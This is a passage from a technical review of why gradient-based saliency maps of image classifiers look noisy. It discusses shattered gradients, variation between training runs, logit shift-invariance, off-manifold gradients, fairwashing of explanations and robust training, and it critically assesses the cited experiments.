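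A smooth map in the right place may still score better than a grainy one that picks out the same region. In a repeat of the test that used random noise in place of hidden pixels, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score, where lower is better, got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. The insertion test adds back whole patches of an object when the map is smooth and scattered dots when it is grainy, so the classifier may recognise the object sooner with a smooth map.

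The positive and negative squares of a checkerboard can cancel when the filter is applied to the gradient, but not when it is applied to the finished heat map, which shows only the sizes of the rates. For the plain gradient on ResNet50, filtering the finished map still raised faithfulness to 0.28, the same as filtering the gradient first. For SmoothGrad, filtering the gradient first was better, at 0.37 compared with 0.32. The improvement for the plain gradient may therefore come mostly from showing regions instead of pixels.

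### Gradients that change from one picture to the next

A gradient can also be noisy in the sense that it changes erratically when the picture changes slightly, so two nearly identical photographs can have very different saliency maps. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that deep networks tend to have such gradients before training.

They studied networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. To make the effect easy to see, they used networks with a single number as input, random weights and 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

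The explanation involves counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of the weights along it if every ReLU on the path is on, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that each picture switches on half the units in every layer and that any two pictures have a quarter of the units on in common, as they would if coin tosses decided. Then of the units that are on for the first picture, half are also on for the second. A path needs all its units on, so the fraction of the first picture's active paths that are also active for the second halves with each layer. Because the weights are random with mean zero, contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, and the correlation between the two gradients equals the shared fraction:

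correlation = 1/2ᴸ,

where L is the number of layers. After ten layers, it is about 0.001.

ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that many paths bypass the ReLUs. With the usual rescaling between layers, the correlation falls only as about 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers and β sets how much each layer adds. For a ResNet with 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of about 0.7 when β is 0.1 and about 0.1 when β is 1. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 images. In plain networks, the similarities between the gradients for different images quickly disappeared with depth, while in a ResNet they were still visible at 50 layers.

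These results are for networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Very shattered networks are also hard to train. On CIFAR-10, a plain ReLU network with 198 layers did worse than a linear model, while a similar network with starting weights chosen to prevent shattering did about as well as a ResNet. So the classifiers people use are probably among the less affected. The coin-toss assumption also suits two unrelated pictures better than two nearly identical ones, which mostly switch on the same units.

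Even so, the gradients of trained networks change a lot when the picture changes slightly. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, added slight random changes to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded the largest resulting change in the gradient. For a trained ResNet50, this change averaged 95% of the gradient's length. Two unrelated gradients of equal length would differ by about 141% of that length. The figure for PVT, a vision transformer without ReLUs, was 103%, so sudden switching in ReLUs can't be the only cause.

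### Irrelevant features that stay in the network

A saliency map often shows bright specks on plain background, where nothing helps identify the object. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed that the specks appear because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if at least one unit in every layer is on at the corresponding place. If the network switched off all irrelevant features, the background of the map would be dark.

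Kim and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can highlight pixels that contain no information. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random values and trained a network on these images. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient was clearly non-zero on the patch. They concluded that saliency maps can be misleading.

This is too strong, because the patch may matter to the network even though it is irrelevant to the task. When they measured how much attribution fell on the patch, they had used the same patch in every image. Training on a single version of the patch does little to make a network insensitive to it, so altering the patch might well change the logit. The gradient would then correctly measure the network's sensitivity, although we could learn nothing from that sensitivity about how the network distinguishes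 cats from dogs.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues blanked out parts of the network's intermediate layers in random order for 100 correctly classified images, and measured how far the correct class's logit stayed ahead of its closest rival. This lead shrank much more when they blanked out parts that corresponded to the object than when they blanked out the background. Yet in the examples they inspected, background features were about as likely as object features to stay active through the network. They judged this by eye and left a systematic count to later work.

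They also traced the gradient backward through Inception-v4, a large ImageNet classifier. In the background, the gradient was fairly small near the output but grew as the backward pass multiplied it by each layer's weights. Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every unit where the product of activation and gradient is below a threshold. In most of the comparisons, the threshold blocked 98% of units. The maps are much cleaner, but any method that blocks nearly every unit in each layer is bound to produce sparse maps, so their appearance is weak evidence for the diagnosis.

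### Differences between training runs

If patterns in the data determine the gradient, separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, tested this by training 30 copies of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images. Their accuracy on the validation images ranged from 87% to 89%.

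For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean μ of the 30 logit gradients and the standard deviation σ at each pixel value. They then divided the Euclidean length of one by that of the other:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

A ratio above 1 means the part the networks share is larger than the part in which they differ. The average was 0.59 for ResNet18 on these images. Across three designs (ResNet18, the deeper ResNet101 and VGG19) and two data sets, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. Thirty unrelated gradients would give about 0.18, because their mean would not be exactly zero.

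The squared length of a single network's gradient averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so the part shared across training runs makes up SNR²/(1 + SNR²) of it, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This share is 16% for a ratio of 0.44 and 26% for a ratio of 0.59. By this measure, about three quarters or more of a typical gradient is specific to one training run.

This gives a rough idea of how much of a gradient consists of patterns in the data and how much is a quirk of one network, a question that the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues left open. It is only rough because several textures may predict the same class, and different networks may learn to use different ones. Each network's gradient would then contain real patterns that mostly disappear from the average. When Woerl and colleagues looked at the maps one after another, they had the impression that the networks were partly focusing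 on different features of the same class.

Several checks suggest that the variation isn't specific to the experimental set-up. A slower, more conventional training method gave a ratio of 0.79, still below 1. In a separate comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so randomness during training is enough to produce very different gradients. The ratio for an image also didn't depend on how well the networks classified it.

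Woerl and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by training many small networks on pictures of clothing, 20 for each combination of settings. Wider layers raised the ratio roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as expected if a wide layer averages over many independent paths. Extra layers lowered it, and adding either ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. The simplest linear networks had by far the highest ratios. The components that make a single network's gradient grainy or unstable therefore also make the gradient vary more between networks.

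More elaborate saliency methods did not remove the variation. On the ten ImageNet classes with ResNet18, SmoothGrad had a ratio of 0.68, and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, had a ratio of only 0.39. Of the methods tested, only GradCAM had ratios above 1. It uses the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels, so its maps are coarse.

Averaging the gradients of many networks is the straightforward way to reduce this noise. The part the networks share stays the same, while the noise shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks improves the ratio of shared part to noise about 5.5 times. In the paper's examples, the averaged maps look much cleaner. The drawback is that explaining one prediction requires training dozens of networks.

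Whether to use the average depends on the purpose. Woerl and colleagues had in mind scientists who train a classifier to learn about the world, for instance to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. For these scientists, anything specific to one network is a distraction. Someone checking a particular classifier before using it needs to see what is specific to that network, because it may have real sensitivities of its own that an average over 29 others would hide. Woerl and colleagues also say that the variation does not make any single map wrong.

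### Softer gates in the backward pass

Satkiewicz and colleagues change how the backward pass treats ReLUs and max-pooling. For a given picture, each ReLU acts as a gate that is either fully open or fully shut. With all the gates fixed, the network is a linear function of the pixels, apart from constant terms, and its weights can be drawn as an image. Satkiewicz and colleagues call these weights the pullback. For a network made of ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers, the pullback is identical to the input gradient, including its noise.

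On this view, the problem is that a hard gate treats nearly equal cases very differently. Suppose a logit is the sum of two ReLU units, one that responds to a bird's neck and one that responds to its beak. If the beak unit's input is slightly below zero, its gate is shut and the beak is missing from the gradient. A tiny change to the picture could open the gate, and the beak would then appear in the gradient at full strength.

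Their soft pullback keeps the forward pass as it is, so every logit and decision stays the same. On the way back, it replaces the ReLU's gate of 0 or 1 with

gate = Φ(z/τ),

where z is the input to the ReLU, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and τ sets how soft the gate is. With their choice of τ = 0.6, a unit with z = −0.3 gets a gate of 0.31, one with z = 0.3 gets 0.69, and one with z = −1.2 gets only 0.02. For max-pooling, every position in the window receives a share of the rate, with larger values getting larger shares. With their settings, two values of 1.0 and 0.9 would receive 58% and 42%.

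If small changes to the picture make z vary around its present value like a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the gate is open. The soft pullback therefore approximates the average gradient over similar pictures, and it takes little more computation than one backward pass. The approximation assumes that the units vary independently, which is probably not quite true in a real network.

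They compared gradients with pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet50, the shallower network VGG11 and PVT. In PVT, the pullback differs from the gradient mainly because it treats attention weights and similar quantities as fixed. They tested each in four procedures: on its own, averaged over noisy pictures, averaged over noisy pictures and noisy weights, and followed for several steps. Applying five measures to each procedure on each network gave 60 comparisons. In the latest version of the paper, pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were unclear. The 46 were 33 of the 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks and 13 of the 20 on PVT.

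The single-step results for ResNet50 are among the best:

| Measure | Gradient | Soft pullback | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity: error in predicting the effect of replacing patches with noise | 83.3 | 6.0 | lower |
| Focus: share of the attribution on the right pictures in a mosaic | 0.63 | 0.75 | higher |
| Faithfulness correlation: match between a region's attribution and the effect of masking it | 0.24 | 0.39 | higher |
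| Monotonicity correlation: match between pixels' attribution and how much the logit varies when they change | 0.28 | 0.42 | higher |
| Max sensitivity: largest change in the map after slight changes to the picture | 0.95 | 0.12 | lower |

Pullbacks did better in all 24 comparisons on infidelity and focus and in 11 of 12 on max sensitivity, but in only 11 of 24 on the two correlation measures.

The large drop in infidelity comes from a test that replaces whole patches of a picture with noise, whereas a gradient is accurate only for small changes. For a small enough change, by definition, no other set of weights can predict the logit better than the gradient. The result suggests that the soft pullback is a better guide to what happens when parts of a picture disappear. It is a worse guide to the effect of an adversarial perturbation of one brightness level, because that perturbation acts on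 the original network with its hard gates.

The choice of settings raises a concern similar to the one about FORGrad. Infidelity on ResNet50 was 6.0 with τ at 0.6 and 25.5 with τ at 0.3. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe their settings as a balance between the scores and how clear the images look to people. A method tuned partly for clarity will tend to produce clear images, so their clarity is weak evidence that the method is faithful.

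Their most striking images come from following the soft pullback for several steps, which can add the neck and beak of an ostrich to a photograph of something else. The same number of steps along the ordinary gradient mostly adds noise. But the soft pullback steps did worse on a check of whether the maps for two different classes differ. On ResNet50, the average correlation between the two maps was 0.21, compared with 0.002 for steps along the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that classes share visual features and that the method reuses them.

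Attractive maps have misled researchers before. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, two earlier methods that modify the backward pass, partly reconstruct the input picture regardless of what the network decides. Satkiewicz (2025) announced an early version of the pullback method on the forum LessWrong, in *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*. A commenter objected that the example images were weaker evidence than they seemed, because various saliency methods had produced illusions.

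Satkiewicz replied that the method could still be considered faithful, arguing that a trained ReLU network approximates a simpler model, linear in features built from the network's paths, and that pullbacks reveal this model's decision boundary. This argument depends on a theory that the latest version of the paper mentions only as a hypothesis for future work. Satkiewicz also pointed out that clear features specific to the target class appeared after only five plain steps, with nothing added to make the images look natural. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the images look as they do because of heavy processing. The latest version supports the method mainly with the 60 comparisons, and it does not report the standard check for such illusions, which is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

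## The view that training leaves gradients free in directions images never take

Training adjusts a classifier until it gives the right probabilities for photographs. It puts little or no limit on changes to the network that leave those probabilities the same, and some of these changes completely alter the input gradient. These changes are possible because the softmax cancels any term that all the logits share, and also because photographs vary in so few of the possible directions in pixel space that the network's response to the other directions hardly affects training.

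### A term that all the logits share

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a simple property of the softmax. With two classes, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(f₁) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(f₂ − f₁)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the logits. Now add the same function of the picture, h(x), to both. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(h), which cancels, so every possible picture gets the same probabilities as before. But the gradient of the first logit changes from ∇f₁ to ∇f₁ + ∇h, where ∇ stands for the input gradient, and h can be any smooth function.

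For example, choosing h = −f₁ makes the first logit zero for every picture, so that logit's saliency map is blank even though the classifier makes the same decisions. If h is instead a weighted sum of pixel values whose large weights spell out a word, that word appears in the maps for both classes.

A shared term cancels in the difference between two logits, because (f₁ + h) − (f₂ + h) = f₁ − f₂. The gradient of this difference shows how each pixel changes one class's score relative to the other's. With more classes, subtracting the average logit from each one also removes the shared term. The gradients of the probabilities and of the loss are unaffected by it, since both depend only on differences between logits. Training therefore fixes a single logit only up to a shared term, although Simonyan and colleagues had good reason to prefer logits to probabilities.

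Loss gradients have a different weakness. They can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change each entry of its gradient by as much as m × ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each entry of the gradient can change by 1. Unlike a shared term, the ripple slightly alters the probabilities, so the classifiers with and without it are only nearly the same.

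*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a classifier to guide an image generator, cites the shared-logit argument as a reason to choose a robust model. It argues that adversarial training depends directly on the model's gradients, which makes them hard to change arbitrarily. This reason doesn't quite work, though there may be other good ones. Adversarial training uses the loss and its gradient, and a term shared by all the logits cancels out of both, so adversarial training constrains that term no more than ordinary training does.

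### An implicit model of the data

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that the maps of standard models show objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. They treat exp(fᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the probability density of picture x among pictures of class i. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives the softmax. On this reading, the logit gradient is the gradient of a log-density, so it points towards pictures more typical of the class. They hypothesize that gradient maps look meaningful when this implicit density is close to the real one.

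To test it, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training term called score matching, which pulls its log-density gradients towards those of the data. Nobody knows the real density, but up to a constant, the mismatch equals the average over the data of

(sum of the second derivatives of fᵢ) + ½‖∇fᵢ‖²,

which contains only the network's own derivatives. They estimated the second derivatives from how much the logit changed on average when they added a little noise. Another network had the opposite treatment, anti-score-matching, which pushes the second derivatives up to a limit. A third had a plain gradient penalty.

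They then started from random inputs, followed the gradient of a class's logit, and checked whether an independently trained classifier recognised the class in the result.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

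The gradient maps were clearer with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest with anti-score-matching, as the hypothesis predicts. However, score matching contains a gradient penalty, the term ½‖∇fᵢ‖², and the plain penalty produced the most recognisable images although it does not model the data. The improvement may therefore come from smaller and smoother gradients. The standard network's implicit density was higher for noisy pictures than for real ones, so it is a doubtful explanation for the structure in standard maps. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a good density.

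In another test, they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured how well accuracy held up. The standard network's accuracy held up better when the pixels were chosen using the score-matched network's gradients than when they were chosen using its own. They took this as evidence that the score-matched gradients are more explanatory. But one network's gradients can't reveal another's quirks, so maps probably do well on this test by locating the object.

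### Along the manifold and away from it

Training leaves the gradient free in off-manifold directions, even for differences between logits. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. A linear model multiplies this pixel by a weight, and the product is zero whatever the weight is. Each training step changes the weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weight keeps its random starting value. The gradient map shows that random value at the corner. No single pixel stays constant across photographs, but many combinations of pixels hardly vary.

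The directions in which a picture can change slightly and still lie on the data manifold form its tangent space. Any gradient g splits into a part g_on within the tangent space and a part g_off at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem

‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖².

If the gradient pointed in no preferred direction, each dimension would hold the same share of its squared length on average. For 150,528 inputs and a manifold with 50 dimensions, the off-manifold share would be

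1 − 50/150,528 ≈ 99.97%.

The figure of 50 is illustrative but reasonable, since Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 45 dimensions for photographs of this size from the distances between neighbouring images. If the gradient had no preferred direction, its on-manifold part would be √(50/150,528), or about 1.8%, of its whole length, and so would be hard to see in a map. Real gradients do have preferred directions, so the size of the on-manifold part depends on how strongly they favour the manifold.

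### Changing the explanation but not the behaviour

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that freedom in off-manifold directions is enough to produce almost any saliency map. For any classifier and any target map, a second classifier exists that has the same output everywhere on the data manifold and a gradient that nearly matches the target. When both maps are rescaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the mean squared error between them is at most k/d, where k is the number of dimensions of the manifold and d is the number of inputs. This bound is about 0.0003 in the example above.

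They illustrate the idea with a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender, coded as 1 or −1, and income. The score gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so its gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which are always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which suggests that the decision depends almost entirely on money.

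No such formula is available for images, so Anders and colleagues trained a second network to copy the first one's outputs while producing explanation maps that showed the number 42. They used VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. On test images, the structural similarity between the new maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

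The manipulation was deliberate, so it shows that such gradients are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. The manipulated maps are also accurate in a narrow sense, because the bank's score would change sharply if someone's taxes were not 40% of their income. But they describe the response to cases that never occur, which doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

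As a remedy, Anders and colleagues kept only the part of the explanation that lies in the tangent space. If two classifiers agree everywhere on the manifold, this part of their gradients must be the same. For digits and clothing, they estimated the tangent space by fitting a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 has too few similar images for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. Small changes to these numbers move the reconstructed picture along the tangent directions. The calculation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

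After this projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, and both were less noisy than the unprojected maps. Anders and colleagues also found the projected maps considerably harder to manipulate directly. They infer that the off-manifold part of an ordinary gradient is essentially random. This would fit the large differences that Woerl and colleagues found between training runs, but neither study tested whether those differences lie off the manifold.

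### Maps that lie closer to the manifold

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an ordinary gradient lies along the manifold. They built a data set with a known manifold so that they wouldn't have to estimate it. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, then used its decoder, the half that turns numbers into a picture, to generate 1,024-pixel images of new digits from ten numbers each. The exact tangent space at each image can be computed from the decoder.

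Their measure is the length of the on-manifold part divided by the length of the whole gradient. A random direction would average about √(10/1,024), or 0.1. The gradients averaged 0.31 for a standard model and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. In terms of squared length, as in the split above, roughly 90% of the standard gradient and 54% of the robust one lay off the manifold, even on this simple task.

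The standard gradient was closer to the manifold than a random direction on all six data sets. On the generated digits, it started no closer than chance, moved rapidly towards the manifold early in training, and then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this drift.

They also asked people to compare maps without telling them what the maps were.

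| Maps compared (average on-manifold fraction) | Question | Choices for each map |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: gradient (0.27) or gradient times pixel value (0.43) | Which better highlights the object? | 36 and 217 of 300 |
| Digits: off-manifold part (0) or on-manifold part (1) | Which is more structured? | 0 and 580 of 600 |
| Digits: two maps of the same image, chosen at random (0.32 and 0.38) | Which is more structured? | 143 and 315 of 600 |

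The first two results are less impressive than they look. Multiplying a gradient by the pixel values adds the picture's outlines to the map, which would help people find the object even if the gradient were random. The on-manifold part of a digit map will look like pen strokes because the tangent space contains only ways in which a digit can change. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured but gives no information about the model. They therefore propose closeness to the manifold as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation. The third comparison is the most informative, and it showed a clear but weaker preference.

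A gradient also may not need to lie on the data manifold to be a good explanation. In one of Bordt and colleagues' proofs, the data points lie on a closed curve, and their class depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. About half of the curve runs parallel to that coordinate and the rest at right angles to it. The best classifier makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first coordinate. The gradient is therefore on the manifold, running along the curve, for about half the data and entirely off it for the rest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that good accuracy does not keep gradients on the manifold. But in both halves the gradient points along the only coordinate that determines the class, so an off-manifold gradient can still be a good explanation.

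### Robustness off the manifold

The high figure for the robust model raises the question of why adversarial training moves gradients towards the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an answer as part of an account of perceptually aligned gradients, input gradients that look to people like parts of the object or class. They begin with two definitions. Let u be random noise and u_off its off-manifold part. A model f is ρ-off-manifold robust at a picture x if

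average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ.

A small ρ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in output. The model's gradient is ρ-aligned with the manifold if

‖g − g_on‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ,

so that at most a share ρ of its squared length lies off the manifold.

Their Theorem 1 states that these conditions are equivalent, with the same ρ, for Gaussian noise whose size σ shrinks to zero. For tiny noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is g·u, and the average of its square is σ²‖g‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second average by the first gives ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², which is the left-hand side of the second definition because g − g_on is g_off.

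The theorem therefore comes close to restating the problem. It makes the problem easier to study, because researchers can test a network's response to noise and draw conclusions about its gradient, but it doesn't explain why any network should have either property. Robust training treats all directions alike, so something else must align the gradient with the manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues give two informal reasons. One concerns training with a gradient penalty, which adds λ‖g‖² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty equals λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². A network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell photographs of different classes apart, so reducing that part raises the ordinary loss. Reducing the off-manifold part doesn't, because no photograph varies in those directions, so training can shrink it almost to zero.

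The other reason comes from linear models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With this penalty, the best weights are always a weighted sum of the training images, so if the images lie in a flat subspace, the weights do too. In the earlier example, weight decay would shrink the black corner pixel's weight to zero, and the random speck would disappear from the map.

### The ideal classifier

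The best possible classifier, known as the Bayes optimal classifier, knows the exact density p(x | i) of pictures in each class i. With equally common classes, it computes

p(i | x) = p(x | i) / (p(x | 1) + p(x | 2) + …).

This formula is undefined away from the manifold, where every density is zero, so Srinivas and colleagues add a little noise to the data. They also divide each picture into a signal and a distractor. If the task is to identify birds and the background is unrelated to the species, the bird is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels statistically independent of the class. The signal manifold describes how the signal varies between pictures.

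Theorem 2 states that the input gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. The proof uses the gradient of the log-probability,

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

Each density gradient on the right lies along the data manifold, so their combination does too. On the distractor pixels, the density gradient is the same for every class. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, so the weighted sum equals that shared gradient, and subtracting it leaves zero. A map of the ideal classifier's log-probability would therefore be dark on the background.

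Density gradients lie exactly along the manifold only for pictures on the manifold. Slightly away from it, a blurred density falls off steeply, and its gradient points back towards the manifold. Bordt and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that this pull is the same for every class, so it also cancels in a log-probability. It can still dominate a single logit, because it is a shared term of the kind Srinivas and Fleuret described.

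Theorem 2 may not apply to many real data sets. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that when the classes are many and varied, backgrounds usually give some information about the class. The whole picture is then signal, so even a perfect classifier's gradient would not single out the object. This is probably true of ImageNet.

They tested the idea with a distractor they controlled, a letter "A" placed above or below each handwritten digit. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

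### Three regimes of robustness

In their main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 to be increasingly robust, using several methods, including adversarial training, gradient penalties and training on noisy images. They estimated the tangent space at each picture with an autoencoder that compresses pictures to 128 numbers. They then changed pictures at random, either along the estimated manifold or away from it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

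To measure perceptual alignment, they compared the network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. If D(x, σ) is the model's cleaned-up version of picture x at noise level σ, then

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

estimates the gradient of the log-density of natural images. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to the score a classifier gives a class. LPIPS, a measure based on the internal responses of AlexNet that agrees well with people's judgements of similarity, then showed how closely the two gradients resembled each other.

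The results fell into three regimes:

| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Resemblance to the diffusion model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Stronger than to on-manifold changes | Strong | High | Low |
| Well-matched robustness (they call it "Bayes-aligned") | Weaker than to on-manifold changes | About as strong as before | Still high | Highest |
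| Excessive robustness | Weak | Falling | Falls steeply | Falls again |

The pattern was similar across training methods. The gradients of adversarially trained networks on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures also became more perceptually aligned up to a point and then less so. The later decline counts against the simpler idea that gradients look better just because they are smaller or smoother. In the excessive regime, the network stops responding to differences between natural images, and both its accuracy and its gradient maps get worse.

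It is unclear how closely the well-matched gradients follow the manifold. The on-manifold and off-manifold changes appear to have had the same total length, but the on-manifold changes were spread over 128 directions and the off-manifold changes over 2,944. By the arithmetic of Theorem 1, a network would respond equally to both if 2,944/3,072, or 96%, of its gradient's squared length were off the manifold. A somewhat weaker response to off-manifold changes is therefore compatible with a gradient that is still mostly off the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the stronger claim that greater robustness off the manifold than on it forces gradients to lie approximately along it, which would require a very large difference in robustness.

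The comparison with the diffusion model has a related problem. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits, which gives ten times the gradient of the average logit. Subtracting the average logit from every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they compared the diffusion model with a part of the network that has no effect on its decisions. They found the same pattern with a single class's logit, but that logit also includes the average. Robust networks may well contain a rough model of natural images, but a gradient that reflects this model need not show how the network tells a cat from a dog. Comparing the diffusion model with the gradients of differences between logits would be a better test.

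### Estimated manifolds and invisible patterns

For photographs, all of these measurements depend on an estimated manifold, and the estimation method may bias them toward finding large off-manifold gradients. An autoencoder that represents each picture with 128 numbers has to discard most detail, and it keeps mainly the strong, visible variation that helps most to reconstruct the picture. If CIFAR-10 contains the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, the autoencoder will probably drop them. The analysis will then count them as off-manifold, although they occur in real photographs and help to identify the class. A large off-manifold gradient could therefore come from such patterns or from directions that training left unconstrained, and these measurements would not distinguish the two.

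The same difficulty affects the ideal classifier. In the example with one strong and one faint input, the ideal classifier was 100 times more sensitive to the faint one. If the manifold includes that faint direction, a gradient can lie on the manifold and still look meaningless to people. Otherwise, most of the ideal classifier's gradient is off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues suppose that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. This can be true only if faint predictive patterns are rare in natural images or too weak to dominate the gradient.

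Theorem 1 also holds only for vanishing noise. For larger changes, the manifold must not be too curved, which Srinivas and colleagues expect of natural images, and the gradient must stay roughly constant. Satkiewicz and colleagues' measurements on ResNet50 showed that the gradient does not stay roughly constant in a standard network, so a gradient that lies along the manifold at one picture may point away from it at a nearly identical one.

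Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training makes networks robust off the manifold. The freedom of gradients off the manifold also cannot explain every adversarial perturbation, because Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples on the manifold as well, in 2019 work that Salvatore and colleagues cite.

More recent measurements support part of the view. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied face classifiers using images from a generator, for which they could compute the manifold's tangent space exactly. The loss gradients of standard models were only slightly closer to this tangent space than random directions were, even as the classifiers became more confident about the generated faces, so confidence did not depend on alignment. Averaging the gradients of several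 slightly altered copies of an image gave a direction closer to the tangent space, as one would expect if the off-manifold part changes erratically from copy to copy. But the generator's manifold is not necessarily the relevant one. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that the signal manifold, which depends on the task and the data, is similar to the generator's manifold only if the generator captures what matters for the task.

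It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data and how much from the design of the networks. The off-manifold view and the view that gradients are mostly noise disagree on this question. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested many networks on images of different sizes and found that a large number of inputs is a fundamental factor in adversarial examples, but it leaves open which of the two is the main cause.

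Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, question the manifold picture's assumption that training images lie close enough together to reveal a continuous surface, since many data sets are too sparse for that. They studied data so sparse that a model can fit each training example independently of the others. They proved that if the gradient and the constant term at each example are limited in size, the classifier with the lowest loss has a gradient at each training image that is exactly parallel to that image. Among classifiers under a similar constraint, it is also the most robust to small changes.

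In their experiments, networks came closer to this state when they had more capacity and moved away from it when random alterations of the training images filled in the gaps between examples. Real image classifiers are probably somewhere in between. To the extent that a robust network behaves this way, its gradient is a scaled copy of the picture. The saliency map would then look like the object only because it reproduces the input, and it would not show which parts of the object the classifier used.

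## Whether pixels with large gradients are the ones the classifier relies on

A person looking at a saliency map usually wants to know which parts of the picture led the classifier to answer "panda", and so how much each part contributes to the present score. A gradient map instead shows the score's sensitivity to each part, which is how fast the score changes when that part changes slightly.

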